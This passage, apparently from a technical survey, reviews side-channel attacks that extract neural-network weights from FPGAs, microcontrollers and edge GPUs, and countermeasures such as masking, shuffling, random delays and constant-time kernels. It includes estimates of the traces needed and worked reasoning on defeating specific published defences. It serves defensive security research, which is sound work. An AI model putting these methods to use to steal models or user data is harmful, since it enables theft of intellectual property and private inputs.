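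*ModuloNET* also has stronger proofs, which use the glitch-extended probing model. In this model, a probe on a wire reads every value that feeds into that wire, back to the last register. A gadget that is secure in this model stays secure regardless of the order in which signals arrive. The gate that leaked after 270,000 traces could not be proven secure this way, because all the shares enter the lookup table together.

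At 1.5 MHz, the full network would have taken 1.9 seconds per inference, so the researchers tested a version with 64 neurons per hidden layer. They found no first-order leakage in 2 million traces, or in 10 million traces covering a short window.

### Masking as an option in software

A custom circuit runs only the network it was designed for. In *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference* (2023), Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues attached a masked coprocessor to a small programmable processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. Developers write the network in C and can switch masking on or off for each layer.

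The test network had 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 10 outputs, and ran at 10 MHz on a Spartan-6. The researchers set all but eight pixels to zero and guessed a neuron's eight remaining weights together, which gives 256 combinations. The attack succeeded with 6,000 traces when masking was off and failed with 1 million when it was on. When they switched off masking for a single layer, TVLA detected leakage in that layer but not in the masked hidden or output layers.

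A masked inference took 10,150 cycles, about twice the 4,997 of an unmasked one. The coprocessor has two arithmetic units, which each handle one share in a masked layer and work on different products in an unmasked layer. This makes the comparison more relevant to GPUs than those between separate circuits, because masking on a GPU would also take capacity away from useful computation. However, the factor of two doesn't account for the coprocessor's dedicated circuits for generating random numbers and converting between types of shares, which do no useful work when masking is off.

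The paper also compares the coprocessor with the masked software of Athanasiou and colleagues. For a network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, it estimates 467,000 cycles for the coprocessor and almost 20 million for the software on a microcontroller. The coprocessor figure is a projection from the smaller test network, so the 42-fold difference is approximate. A masked GPU kernel would also be software, without the coprocessor's dedicated masking circuits.

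For networks with 8-bit weights, Dubey and colleagues outline a design that splits the pixels into shares and multiplies each share by the plain weight. This would bring back the leak from even weights, which one-bit weights avoid because +1 and −1 are both odd. All of the group's binarised designs rely on the weights being odd, since they mask the pixels and the neurons' outputs but not the weights. A GPU running an INT8 network would have to mask its weights as well, which would add more computational overhead than any of these prototypes indicate.

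### A chip designed for masking

Maji, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) presented a custom chip at ISSCC, a major chip design conference, in *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters and Inputs*. A threshold implementation divides a calculation among several small circuits, none of which receives all the shares of a secret, so no circuit can produce a glitch that depends on the secret, even if signals arrive in the wrong order. A first-order masked AND gate usually needs three shares with this method, while other methods can use two.

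*A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes a 28-nanometre chip that covers 0.159 square millimetres and runs at 125 MHz, much faster than the FPGA prototypes. Masking increased the area by 64 per cent and the energy by a factor of 5.5. According to slides by Maji (2022), the design also encrypts the weights with the Trivium cipher.

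The area overhead is small compared with those of the FPGA designs, but it includes the chip's memory, while the FPGA figures cover only logic. The energy overhead is more relevant to embedded devices. A device already running at its power limit can complete fewer than a fifth as many inferences per second if masking multiplies the energy of each one by 5.5. A GPU without special masking circuits might well do worse.

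### Faster masked software

In *ARMOR* (2026), Shin and colleagues mask inference in software. They find the sign of a masked number with lookup tables in memory instead of the 31-step loop used by Athanasiou and colleagues.

Masked tables generally save time by processing several bits at once. Suppose a program must compute whether the lowest four bits of two shares produce a carry when added, and those bits are 9 in the first share. It prepares a table with 16 entries, one for each possible value in the second share. Entries 7 to 15 contain a 1, because adding 7 or more to 9 gives at least 16, which produces a carry. Entries 0 to 6 contain a 0. The program then draws a random bit and, if it is 1, inverts the whole table. If the second share's bits are 12, entry 12 gives the carry in masked form, and the true carry never appears in a register. At four bits per step, the program covers 32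 bits in eight steps.

Building a 16-entry table takes longer than adding four bits, so a program usually saves time only if it uses the table more than once. In this simple scheme, reusing the table means reusing the random share it was built from.

Shin and colleagues removed some gadgets because they reduced accuracy, probably including the step that drops surplus fractional bits from each share. A binarised network doesn't need that step because it can work with whole numbers throughout.

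The code that Shin and colleagues published in June 2026 runs a binarised network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs on an ordinary PC. One mode counts clock cycles and the other checks for errors that masking introduces. In their example output, masking causes no errors in the hidden or output layer over 10,000 images. The network misclassifies 1,097 of the images, but not because of masking.

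Neither mode measures leakage, so the 42 per cent improvement over earlier masked software is evidence only about speed on a PC. The code produces no trace count to compare with those of the FPGA prototypes.

The speed-up may also be smaller for other networks. Binarised sums need no multiplications, so the activation function takes a larger share of the total time. In a large dense layer with ordinary weights, the masked ReLU is such a small part of the computation that speeding it up would hardly matter. It would matter more in convolutional layers with small filters and few channels.

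### How strong the tests are

The table compares the FPGA designs. "Logic" means lookup tables and flip-flops together. The last column multiplies the logic and time overheads, because a designer can often save time by adding logic.

| Design | Clock in test | Most traces without first-order leakage | Cycles | Logic | Cycles × logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet* | 24 MHz | 100,000, except the sign bit | 2.3× | 2.3× | 5.2× |
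| *BoMaNet* | 24 MHz | 2 million | 1.03× | 5.9× | 6.1× |
| Same, with faster adder and shuffling | 1.5 MHz | 2 million | 1.03× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| *ModuloNET* | 1.5 MHz | 2 million (10 million in a short window) | 1.0× | 3.6× | 3.6× |
| RISC-V coprocessor | 10 MHz | 2 million | 2.0× | same circuit | at least 2× |

The FPGA boards are much quieter than a Jetson Nano, so each trace reveals more, and a test with two million traces can't be compared directly with the up to 20 million that attackers have recorded on a Jetson Nano. A better measure is how many times more traces the masked design withstood than the unmasked one. For the coprocessor, the attack succeeded with 6,000 traces on the unmasked design and failed with 1 million on the masked one, a factor of at least 167. On the Jetson Orin Nano, where recovering an INT8 weight took 300,000 traces on average, an evaluator would need 50 million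 traces to demonstrate the same factor. Recording them at 3 million a day would take about 17 days, which is tedious but feasible.

Dubey and colleagues argue that a masked network doesn't have to withstand more than a few million traces, because with that many queries an attacker could recover a network like theirs just by analysing its outputs. This may be true of small networks that return detailed scores, but many products reveal much less about their outputs, and a correlation attack doesn't need the outputs at all.

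A more serious limitation is that the TVLA tests compared a fixed image with random images but used the same weights for both. These tests can detect signals that depend on the image, which correlation attacks with known inputs exploit. Signals that depend only on a weight, such as the power drawn when the circuit reads it from memory, are the same in both sets of traces, so the tests can't detect them. Such signals probably exist, since these designs store and load their weights unmasked.

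An attacker could use them by recording signals from an identical device with known weights and comparing those signals with the target's. *ModuloNET* explicitly excludes such profiled attacks from its threat model. The attacker in most GPU studies has an identical device, so a test of a masked GPU should vary the weights as well as the images.

Most of the tests also used dense layers, which apply each weight only once per inference, so they don't show how much a second-order attacker would gain from convolutional layers, which reuse weights. *ModuloNET* included a convolutional network but tested it only for first-order leakage, with 1 million traces.

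The FPGA researchers measured the whole chip's power consumption, while the GPU attackers used electromagnetic probes. A probe that picks up one part of a circuit more strongly than another could record the two shares at different strengths. The first-order proofs cover this case because each share is random on its own, but the number of traces a second-order attack needs might change.

### What a GPU programmer can copy

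The change of arithmetic in *ModuloNET* should transfer best to GPUs. A GPU's 32-bit integer additions already wrap around at 2³², and the sums in an INT8 network normally stay well below that limit. Developers could therefore use uniform arithmetic shares without retraining the network, and would avoid the sign-bit leak in *MaskedNet*. However, an INT8 network must scale each 32-bit sum back down to 8 bits before the next layer. Binarised networks avoid this step, so the FPGA prototypes offer no tested way to mask it.

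Layer-by-layer masking should also work on a GPU, since it depends mostly on software. The coprocessor used a few extra registers to keep the masked and unmasked layers separate. Each GPU layer usually runs in its own kernel, so a developer could mask some kernels and leave others unchanged.

The low latency of *BoMaNet* won't carry over to a GPU. *BoMaNet* works on 101 neurons in rotation, much as a GPU switches between warps while one waits for a result, but it kept its speed by adding logic. A GPU has a fixed number of arithmetic units, so extra operations take extra time. The last column of the table is therefore a better guide to the slowdown on a GPU than the cycle count. Even those factors, between 3.6 and 6.1 for the separate circuits, assume one-bit weights and dedicated hardware. *ModuloNET*, for example, draws 96 fresh random bits in every clock cycle from its own generators, whereas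 a GPU would have to use computing time to generate them.

GPU programmers can't prevent glitches. The FPGA designers placed flip-flops between gates and told their software tools not to merge or rearrange the masked parts. A CUDA programmer can choose instructions but can't change the wiring of the adder that executes them. If one instruction receives both shares of a weight, its circuits may briefly combine them, even if the final result is properly masked.

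Hardware designers can also get masking wrong, even with full control of the circuit. The E-ISW masking scheme, proposed in 2024, delays each gate until all its inputs have arrived. Moradi (2026), in *Postponing the Glitches is not Enough*, showed by theoretical analysis that the scheme still has first-order leakage under the conditions its designers intended it for.

Registers and buffers that the programmer can't see can also undermine masked software. Zeitschner and Moradi (2026) point out in *CoMEMS* that manufacturers usually keep their processors' internal design secret, so developers may not know which features cause this problem. They were writing about embedded processors, but Nvidia's GPUs present the same difficulty.

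A programmer could reduce the risk by processing the two shares at different times. *MaskedNet* sent all the first shares through its adders before the second ones, and a GPU could do the same with separate kernels, so that one share would rarely overwrite the other in a register. The activation function still needs both shares in the same kernel, so a developer would have to test that step most carefully for leakage.

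## Random ordering and delays measured on small processors

Masking makes a device compute with different numbers at every inference, which could slow an edge GPU by a factor of about 16. Shuffling adds much less delay because it changes only the order of the calculations from one inference to the next. For example, a neuron with inputs 2, 3 and 5 and weights 4, 1 and 6 adds the products 8, 3 and 30, which total 41 in any order.

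Every product still leaks in every trace, so shuffling can at most increase the number of traces an attacker needs. Researchers have measured that increase mostly on microcontrollers, small processors that execute one instruction at a time.

### How many more traces an attacker needs

If the chip is equally likely to use a given weight at any of n moments, an attacker who looks at a single moment predicts the signal correctly in one trace out of n. In the other traces the chip is using a different weight and input at that moment, so the prediction is unrelated to the signal. The correlation therefore falls by a factor of n, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of n².

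The attacker can do better by adding up the signal at all n moments. The sum always includes the weight's leakage and unrelated signals from the other n − 1 operations. Its variance is n times as large, so the correlation falls only by a factor of √n and the attack needs n times as many traces. Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues give both factors in *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks*, a study of the AES cipher on a microcontroller.

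The table applies them to an attack that needs 300,000 traces without shuffling, which is the average for an INT8 weight on the Jetson Orin Nano. The last column assumes 3 million traces a day.

| Weights shuffled (n) | Traces, one moment | Traces, summing all moments | Recording time with summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (a 3 × 3 filter) | 24 million | 2.7 million | 1 day |
| 64 | 1.2 billion | 19 million | 6 days |
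| 784 (a dense neuron) | 184 billion | 235 million | 78 days |

Shuffling a small filter would therefore delay the attacker by a day. Shuffling protects a large dense layer much better, as long as the order stays secret.

Some designs, such as the masked FPGA circuit of Dubey and colleagues, save effort by randomising only the starting point. With 16 operations, this gives 16 possible orders, compared with about 21 trillion for a full shuffle. The two formulas give the same result for both versions. But Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues showed that once the chip leaks some information about the order, an attacker can consider all 16 starting points, and the implementation can become as easy to attack as an unprotected one. They also found that shuffling amplifies existing noise but can't create it, so it should protect a noisy GPU better than a quiet microcontroller.

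Shuffling within a neuron can't hide the finished sum, which is the same in any order and appears at a predictable moment. An attacker who sets all inputs but one to zero, as Horvath and colleagues did on the GPU, can therefore still isolate a single weight.

*Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (Brosch, Probst and Sigl, DATE conference, 2022) presented an early shuffled network for microcontrollers and concluded that an attack on a commonly used network would no longer be feasible in a reasonable time. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that this design shuffles both the neurons in a layer and the multiplications in each neuron, and prevents attackers from setting the other inputs to zero. An attack on a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons on an ARM Cortex-M4 was estimated to need about 47 million measurements.

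That estimate may assume an attacker who looks at only one moment in each trace. If 10 neurons have 15 inputs each, a weight can appear at 150 positions, so n² is 22,500. Dividing the 47 million traces by n² would then give about 2,100 traces without shuffling. With shuffling, an attacker who summed over all 150 positions would need only about 310,000.

### The division that gave away the order

Programs usually produce the random order with the Fisher-Yates algorithm. It starts with a list of positions and works backwards from the last place. At each step it draws a random number, divides it by the number of places left, and uses the remainder to choose which entry to swap into the current place. With ten places left and a random number of 47, the remainder is 7, so the program swaps entry 7 into the tenth place.

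Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023), in *BLACKJACK*, found that the division leaks. They used an ARM Cortex-M0+, a very small processor that has no division circuit and divides by repeated shifting and subtracting, so the time and power it takes depend on both numbers. The attacker already knows the divisor, because it counts down by one at each step. Their classifiers identified the random number from a single trace with 100 per cent accuracy. A division takes many cycles, so one trace contains far more information about it than about a single-cycle multiplication.

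An attacker who knows every remainder can retrace the swaps, put the pieces of each trace back in their original order, and run the ordinary correlation attack as if nothing had been shuffled.

Ganesan and colleagues proposed BlackJack, a hardware unit that shuffles the steps of a loop without arithmetic division. It splits the steps into groups and keeps a counter for each group. For ten weights in two groups, the counters start at 0 and 5. A random bit selects a counter, the processor runs the step it points to, and the counter increases by one. This gives 252 possible orders. The full design has 16 counters per loop and shuffles up to four nested loops.

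The researchers had no chip with this unit, so they loaded precomputed orders into an ordinary M0+. Without shuffling, an attack on 16 weights succeeded after 30 traces. With shuffling, it still failed after 1,000. But the n² rule predicts that an attack at one moment would need about 7,700 traces, so the test used too few to show that the attack would never succeed.

The paper's claim that an attack would take centuries is also doubtful. It assumes the attacker has to collect traces for every possible order, which would take 4 × 10⁷⁸ years for 64 weights at 1,000 traces a second. In a correlation attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the order. If the attack takes 100 traces without shuffling, as it did for the small network in the paper, the n² rule gives 410,000 traces for 64 weights, which would take about seven minutes to collect at the same rate.

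The counters weaken the shuffle further because a loop can start at only 16 values, however many weights the layer has. With neurons and weights both shuffled, a weight at the start of its group has a 1 in 256 chance of coming first. An attack on that first step would need about 6.6 million traces, which take less than two hours to record at 1,000 a second. Weights deeper in a group vary more in position.

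BlackJack's advantage is its low overhead. In simulations of seven networks, it added an average of 0.56 per cent to the running time, 2.46 per cent to the chip's area and 3.28 per cent to its power. Software shuffling roughly doubled the running time, and for one network with a large dense layer it added 271 per cent.

### Repairing the shuffler in software

People who use off-the-shelf processors can't add a hardware unit, so Puškáč and colleagues changed the algorithm. Their version still performs a division that exposes a remainder, but that remainder no longer determines the swap.

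Suppose seven places are left and the random number is 12. The ordinary algorithm divides 12 by 7 and exposes the remainder, 5. The new algorithm first multiplies 12 by a secret number, say 3, and adds a random multiple of 7, say 14. Dividing the result, 50, by 7 exposes a remainder of 1. To recover the original remainder, the program multiplies this 1 by a second secret number, which in this example is also 5. This undoes the multiplication by 3 because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The program does this last step with Blakely's method, which uses only doubling, addition and subtraction.

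The device stores a pair of secret numbers for nearly every input of its largest layer, so the memory overhead is about twice the size of that layer. The new version takes 4 per cent longer to run than ordinary software shuffling for layers of 100 neurons, and 0.49 per cent longer for layers of 1,000. It takes between 4 and 10 per cent longer than running without shuffling.

This is far below the 101 per cent that Ganesan and colleagues measured for software shuffling, probably because their program drew a new order for every neuron. Puškáč and colleagues draw one order per layer and use it for all the layer's neurons. That saves time but repeats a sequence of inputs hundreds of times in each trace. An attacker who knows the inputs might recognise them as the processor loads them, and so work out the order without attacking the division.

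The secret numbers may also protect less than the paper suggests, because an attacker may be able to guess them one at a time. The paper accepts that an attacker can read the exposed remainders, but estimates that a layer with 20 inputs has 2⁴⁵ combinations, too many to try. However, the first secret number alone determines which input goes last, and with 20 inputs it has only eight possible values. The attacker could test these against the last multiplication, keep the value that produces a correlation, and move on to the next secret number. Finding all the secret numbers this way would take at most 126 guesses.

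Puškáč and colleagues ran an ordinary correlation attack against a seven-input neuron on a Cortex-M4 at 7.37 MHz. The attack recovered a floating-point weight with a few hundred traces when there was no shuffling, but only the weight's sign after 50,000 traces with shuffling. The paper attributes the recovery of the sign to the many positive values among the other multiplications.

Seven positions should multiply the number of traces needed by at most 49, so 50,000 traces should have been enough. Even without the countermeasure, the attack had trouble distinguishing the correct weight from similar ones, which may explain why it failed against the countermeasure sooner than the formula predicts. A different attack later had some success against the same countermeasure.

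### What the t-test missed

In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) tested this shuffler on a larger neuron with 784 inputs, again on a Cortex-M4. They changed only the first input and recorded 25,000 traces for each of two sets.

At any one moment, the multiplication that uses the changed input takes place in about 32 of those 25,000 traces. This hardly affects the average, which is all that TVLA compares, but it may affect the shape of the distribution. The researchers therefore used the Anderson-Darling test, which sorts the readings from both sets into a single list and checks whether the sets mix evenly throughout:

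A² = (1/N²) · Σ (2N·M_i − N·i)² / (i(2N − i))

Here N is the number of traces in each set, i runs from 1 to 2N − 1, and M_i is the number of the i lowest readings that come from the first set. If the sets mix perfectly, M_i is half of i and every term is zero. The denominator gives extra weight to differences among the highest and lowest readings. The researchers calculated that a threshold of 11.18 produces as many false alarms as TVLA's threshold of 4.5.

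In one comparison of fixed and random inputs, the t-value stayed below 4.5 throughout, while the Anderson-Darling value crossed its threshold at three points. Three crossings alone are weak evidence, because a trace with 108,300 points should produce about 0.7 false alarms. The Anderson-Darling test gave more convincing evidence by consistently detecting leakage in all four of the paper's comparisons once each set had about 20,000 traces, whereas the t-value generally stayed close to its threshold.

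Mikulec and colleagues then used the result in an attack, multiplying the signals at the two most prominent Anderson-Darling peaks and correlating the product with their predictions. With up to 50,000 traces, the correct exponent of the weight reached first place. It ranked lower when they used the two strongest t-test peaks instead.

An exponent gives a weight's size to within a factor of two, in this case between 0.0625 and 0.125. The researchers attacked a single weight, and the candidates had only 14 different exponents, so a random guess would be right one time in 14. Even so, the result shows that a shuffled network can pass TVLA and leak useful information.

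One of the two peaks came very near the end of the computation, when the sum was complete or almost complete. Because the other 783 inputs were held constant, the finished sum varied only with the first product, regardless of the order in which the products were added. This would explain why shuffling failed to hide the leak, though the paper doesn't identify the cause.

### Random delays and shuffled instructions

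A device can also vary the timing of operations without changing their order. In *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023) added a random delay to each activation function on a Cortex-M4. The delays were meant to hide which function the network uses, which an attacker could otherwise infer from its running time. On this chip, ReLU takes about 0.02 milliseconds, sigmoid 0.45 and tanh 0.52.

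With the delays, a t-test comparing the timing of 5,000 runs on a fixed input with 5,000 on random inputs found no leakage for any of the three functions. But the test didn't compare the functions with each other. Their average times were 6.31, 6.72 and 6.81 milliseconds, so ReLU was still about 0.4 milliseconds faster than sigmoid. An attacker could probably distinguish them by averaging a few thousand runs.

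The paper reports an overhead of 2.8 to 11 per cent for a neuron with 4,096 inputs. The overhead would be much higher for a small filter, because the delay doesn't depend on how much work the neuron does. At the speeds in the paper, nine multiplications and additions take about 0.2 milliseconds, so a delay of 6 milliseconds would make the calculation almost 30 times as long. Breier and colleagues didn't test whether the delays hinder a correlation attack on the weights.

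Narkthong, Luo and Xu (2025), in *ShuffleV*, ran side-channel attacks on processor cores that they built on an FPGA at 50 MHz. They started from Ibex, an open-source RISC-V core with an optional security feature that inserts dummy instructions at random. These instructions vary the timing, but they also change the total running time, so the researchers could keep only traces of similar length. Those traces were mostly well aligned, and the attack worked.

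ShuffleV instead holds the next four instructions in a buffer and picks one at random from those that don't depend on an unfinished result. It works with any program and can insert dummy instructions as well. The researchers attacked a sum of five products and recorded up to 1 million electromagnetic traces for each core:

| Core | Traces needed per weight | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Ibex | 150 to 670 | none |
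| Ibex with dummy instructions | 10,000 to 37,000 | 37.5% |
| ShuffleV | 45,000 to 130,000 for the first four; fifth not found | 13.7% |
| ShuffleV with dummy instructions | none found | 41.8% |

For the first four weights on ShuffleV, the attack left five equally good candidates, giving the attacker a 20 per cent chance of picking the right one. These weights were easier to find because a trigger signal marked the start of the calculation and the buffer had not yet moved instructions far.

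In a full network, the multiplications moved by up to about 13 cycles in one direction and 19 in the other. If they were spread evenly over the 33 possible positions, the n² rule predicts that the fifth weight would take about 730,000 traces, not far below the 1 million in the test. An attacker who summed the signal over the whole window might need only 22,000 traces.

ShuffleV slowed six image classifiers by 9 to 13 per cent and raised a smaller test network's energy use per inference by 14 per cent. The test system needed 23 per cent more lookup tables and 17 per cent more flip-flops. Nvidia would have to change its hardware to use the idea in edge GPUs. Their schedulers already choose among warps that are ready to run, so the nearest equivalent would be the random warp order that Horvath and colleagues suggested in 2024.

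### What a GPU could shuffle

On a microcontroller, n is the number of multiplications that can be reordered. A GPU performs many multiplications at once, and changing the order of simultaneous operations doesn't affect the summed signal that a probe measures. On a GPU, n therefore includes only operations that run at different times or in places the probe can distinguish.

On a Tensor Core, n can be much smaller than the number of weights. The layer that Horvath and colleagues attacked in *Kraken* has 32 filters with nine weights each, or 288 weights. One instruction handles four weights from each of eight filters, so the layer needs three instructions to cover the nine weights and four rounds of these to cover all the filters. A warp that runs these instructions one after another has only 12 steps to shuffle. If an attack needs 300,000 traces without shuffling, an attacker who sums over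 all 12 steps would need 3.6 million, which would take a little more than a day to record.

A developer could also shuffle tiles, the blocks of output values that different groups of threads calculate. The attacker would then know when the GPU uses a weight but not which inputs it is multiplied by at that moment. In the *Kraken* layer, 16 warps apply the same weights to different parts of the image. If all 16 run together, an attacker can add up the predictions for all of them, and the total doesn't depend on which warp handles which part. The probe would have to pick up all the warps about equally, which is harder than measuring one. Larger layers have more tiles than the GPU can process at once, so their order matters more.

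Fine-grained shuffling slows a GPU because it scatters memory reads. If the 32 threads of a warp each read four bytes from neighbouring addresses, the hardware fetches 128 bytes in four pieces of 32 bytes. If the addresses are random, it may have to fetch 32 pieces, or 1,024 bytes, for the same data. The M0+ in the BlackJack study has no cache, and every memory access takes the same time, so its low overhead is weak evidence of how much scattered reads would slow a GPU.

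Shuffling whole tiles or channels keeps neighbouring data together. Each group of threads only has to look up which tile to process, although the GPU may reuse less of the data in its caches. A kernel could also read the data in the normal order, store it in the multiprocessor's fast shared memory and shuffle it there. But random access to shared memory is also slower than ordered access, because threads often have to wait for the same memory bank.

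Shuffling 784 inputs takes less than 2 kB of random data, far less than masking needs, so supplying it is not a serious obstacle. But the GPU has no integer division instruction and divides in a series of simpler steps, so a Fisher-Yates shuffle running on it would need its own leakage test. Developers would also have to write their own kernels, because they can't reorder the work inside TensorRT's.

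The GPU scheduler's irregular timing acts like a small random delay, but it did not stop the published attacks. Horvath and colleagues found that averaging each trace over three to five clock cycles made the leakage clearer, because it combined signals that the scheduler had spread over time. At 920 MHz, five cycles last about 5 nanoseconds. In the far-field experiment, they aligned the traces at several points and combined the results.

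Deliberate delays would therefore have to be much longer than five cycles. They would also have to occur inside the kernel, because a delay before the kernel begins shifts the whole trace, which is easy to correct. Delays that spread an operation evenly over 1,000 cycles, or about a microsecond, could multiply the number of traces an attacker needs by up to 200 compared with the existing five-cycle average. The attacker could reduce that factor by realigning the traces or, as with Ibex, by keeping only those of similar length.

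Horvath and colleagues did not test the shuffling they recommend, so the GPU figures here are calculations. The closest measurement is the t-test of shuffling on Google's Edge TPU, which still showed strong leakage. A direct test on the *Kraken* layer would be practical, because the formula predicts that a successful attack needs 3.6 million traces, which take little more than a day to record.

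## Constant-time kernels and other changes to GPU code

Random delays make a kernel's timing unpredictable. Constant-time code does the opposite: its branches, memory addresses and instruction times don't depend on secret data.

A program can compute ReLU with a branch that skips an instruction when the sum is negative. This saves a cycle or two but reveals the sign to anyone who can time the computation precisely enough. A single instruction that returns the larger of the sum and zero takes the same time for both signs. Constant-time changes like this usually add little overhead and need no random numbers or new hardware.

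Constant-time kernels don't stop a correlation attack, however. If the sum is 7, the instruction writes three 1 bits to the register, and if the sum is −7 it writes none, so the power consumption differs even though the duration is the same.

The kernels that Horvath and colleagues attacked on the Jetson modules were already close to constant-time. Their paper, *BarraCUDA*, describes how each kernel sets up 64 registers for partial sums, repeats a fixed pattern of loads and multiplications, then adds the biases and applies ReLU. If a layer has too few input channels to fill an instruction, the kernel pads the input with zeros and multiplies them anyway. The amount of work depends on the layer's size, not its weights. This regularity may have helped the attackers, because the electromagnetic signal drops almost to zero between the blocks of code, which makes the blocks easy to find in a trace.

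Constant-time programming would therefore add almost nothing to these dense kernels. It matters for code that takes shortcuts.

### Where neural networks take shortcuts

The most common shortcut is to skip multiplications by zero. ReLU produces many zeros, and some accelerators save time and memory by leaving them out of the next layer's computation. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 and a bias of −6, and an attacker slowly raises its only non-zero input. The output stays at zero until the input passes 3, and then the next layer requires more computation. An attacker who notices this change, which doesn't require measuring bit flips, learns that the bias is −3 times the weight.

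Skipping unimportant calculations can also expose users' data. In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, Wu, Tiwari and colleagues studied a network that skipped different calculations for different images, which changed its sequence of memory accesses. They trained a machine learning model to guess from that sequence how the network had classified an image.

Developers can set a network's least useful weights to zero and use a sparse format to skip them. A typical sparse format stores only the remaining weights and their positions. A neuron with 300 remaining weights then takes longer than one with 100, so the timing reveals how many weights each neuron has lost. Rakin expects attackers to use this, among other facts, to train an approximate copy of the network. Nvidia's Ampere GPUs, including the one in the Jetson Orin Nano, support a more regular format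 that keeps two weights out of every four, so each group takes the same time whichever two it keeps.

The time it takes to compute an activation function can also depend on its input, the neuron's weighted sum. For example, programs often calculate tanh with one formula for small numbers and another for large ones. Developers can avoid this by using the same formula for all numbers, though this makes the calculation somewhat slower or less accurate.

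### Weights recovered with a clock

Very small floating-point numbers are the clearest example of weights leaking through timing. In the 32-bit format, nonzero numbers smaller in magnitude than about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ are called subnormal and are stored with fewer significant digits. Many processors have no fast circuit for them and use a slower routine instead. Websites could once use the delay to read pixels they weren't supposed to see, and *Data Dependent Instruction Timing Channels* lists the resulting fixes in Firefox, Safari and Chrome.

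In *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels* (2020), Gongye, Fei and Wahl used the delay to recover an entire small network. On a desktop Intel processor, an ordinary multiplication took 10 cycles and one with a subnormal result took 124. The attacker sets all inputs but one to zero and gradually shrinks the remaining input. If the weight is 0.02, the product becomes subnormal when the input falls below about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁷, and the calculation takes 114 cycles longer. Dividing 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ by that input gives the weight.

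In a layer of 50 neurons, each neuron multiplies the same input by its own weight, so the layer's running time rises in 50 steps. Each step reveals the size of one weight but not which neuron it belongs to. Gongye and colleagues matched weights to neurons using a similar delay in additions, then worked out the signs and biases from the network's outputs.

The network classified handwritten digits and had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and 10 outputs, for a total of about 42,000 parameters. Recovering them took less than an hour, and the copy matched the original's accuracy of 96.04 per cent. The correlation attack on the Jetson Nano would need about 175 days of computing on one graphics card to recover the same number of parameters.

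Gongye and colleagues suggest a simple fix: switching off subnormal numbers so that the processor replaces them with zero. They didn't test it, and they warn that it reduces accuracy and that ordinary floating-point operations also leak a little through their timing. For 32-bit networks the loss of accuracy should be negligible, because a weight of 10⁻³⁹ hardly affects the output. In FP16, numbers smaller in magnitude than about 0.00006 are subnormal, and a trained network may well have weights that small.

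The attack probably wouldn't work on an Nvidia GPU, because its arithmetic units process subnormal numbers at full speed in ordinary multiplications and additions. Even if they didn't, one slow multiplication would delay a whole warp as much as 32 would, so most of the steps in the timing would disappear.

### Addresses that depend on a secret

GPU load times leak information about which memory addresses are read. A warp whose threads read scattered addresses needs more memory requests, because the hardware merges (coalesces) only requests for the same block of data. According to the slides in *Side Channel Analysis and Resiliency Targeting Accelerators*, load time grows linearly with the number of separate requests.

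In 2016 Jiang, Fei and Kaeli used timing measurements to recover a complete AES key from a GPU. Fast AES programs look up values in a table, at positions that depend on both the data and the key. For each guess of a key byte, an attacker can calculate which entries the 32 threads in a warp would read and how many memory requests that would take. The request counts for the correct guess correlate best with the measured times. Correlation attacks on weights use the same statistical method, but with measurements from a probe instead of timings.

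In *RCoal* (2018), Kadam, Zhang and Jog proposed a defence in which the GPU divides each warp into smaller groups and merges memory requests only within a group. The GPU randomly chooses the size of the groups and the threads in each, so the attacker can't calculate the number of requests. Together, these changes made correlation timing attacks 24 to 961 times harder and reduced performance by 5 to 28 per cent. If those factors count the measurements an attacker needs, the strongest version reduced the correlation by a factor of about 31.

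*BCoal* criticises random merging as inefficient because it requires the GPU to turn off its caches and another feature that saves memory bandwidth. It proposes instead adding requests so that each warp's total is one of a few permitted numbers. If the permitted numbers are 4 and 8, for example, a warp that needs five requests makes three extra ones, and an attacker sees only whether the warp needed more than four. Permitting fewer numbers leaks less information but wastes more bandwidth.

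Both defences change the GPU's hardware, and neither would protect the weights in a dense layer. A dense kernel reads its weights and inputs in an order that depends only on the layer's shape, so the number of requests is already the same for every network with that architecture.

The AES results matter more for lookup tables. A language model uses each token of a prompt to look up an embedding, so the addresses could reveal something about the prompt. A sparse layer uses the stored positions of its weights to decide which inputs to read. The lookup tables in masked software are safer, because the program uses a random share as the index and draws a new one for each inference.

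### Leakage from total GPU use

Constant-time kernels still take different times for different layers, because a large layer needs more work than a small one. Another program on the same GPU can observe these differences without a probe, as Kim, Lim and colleagues showed in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026).

By default, programs take turns on an Nvidia GPU. Kim and colleagues found that a turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds and ends early if the program finishes its work. Their spy program runs an empty loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds on its own, slightly more than one turn, so the GPU interrupts it once to run the victim's program. If the loop takes 3.2 milliseconds in total, the victim ran for about 0.5 milliseconds, and the measurement added the other 0.2.

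The researchers repeated this thousands of times and could tell which of 20 well-known image classifiers the victim was training. Their F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, averaged 94.4 per cent on three desktop GPUs. The spy needed no special privileges. Running three other programs at the same time barely changed the score if the researchers had prepared the attack with three running, but the score fell to about 50 per cent if they had prepared it with only one.

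The score was 94.8 per cent when the victim trained on the same images the researchers had practised with and 94.0 per cent when it trained on new ones. The pattern therefore depends mostly on the architecture and hardly on the data, as expected of dense kernels. The attack didn't recover any weights, and the experiments covered training, not inference.

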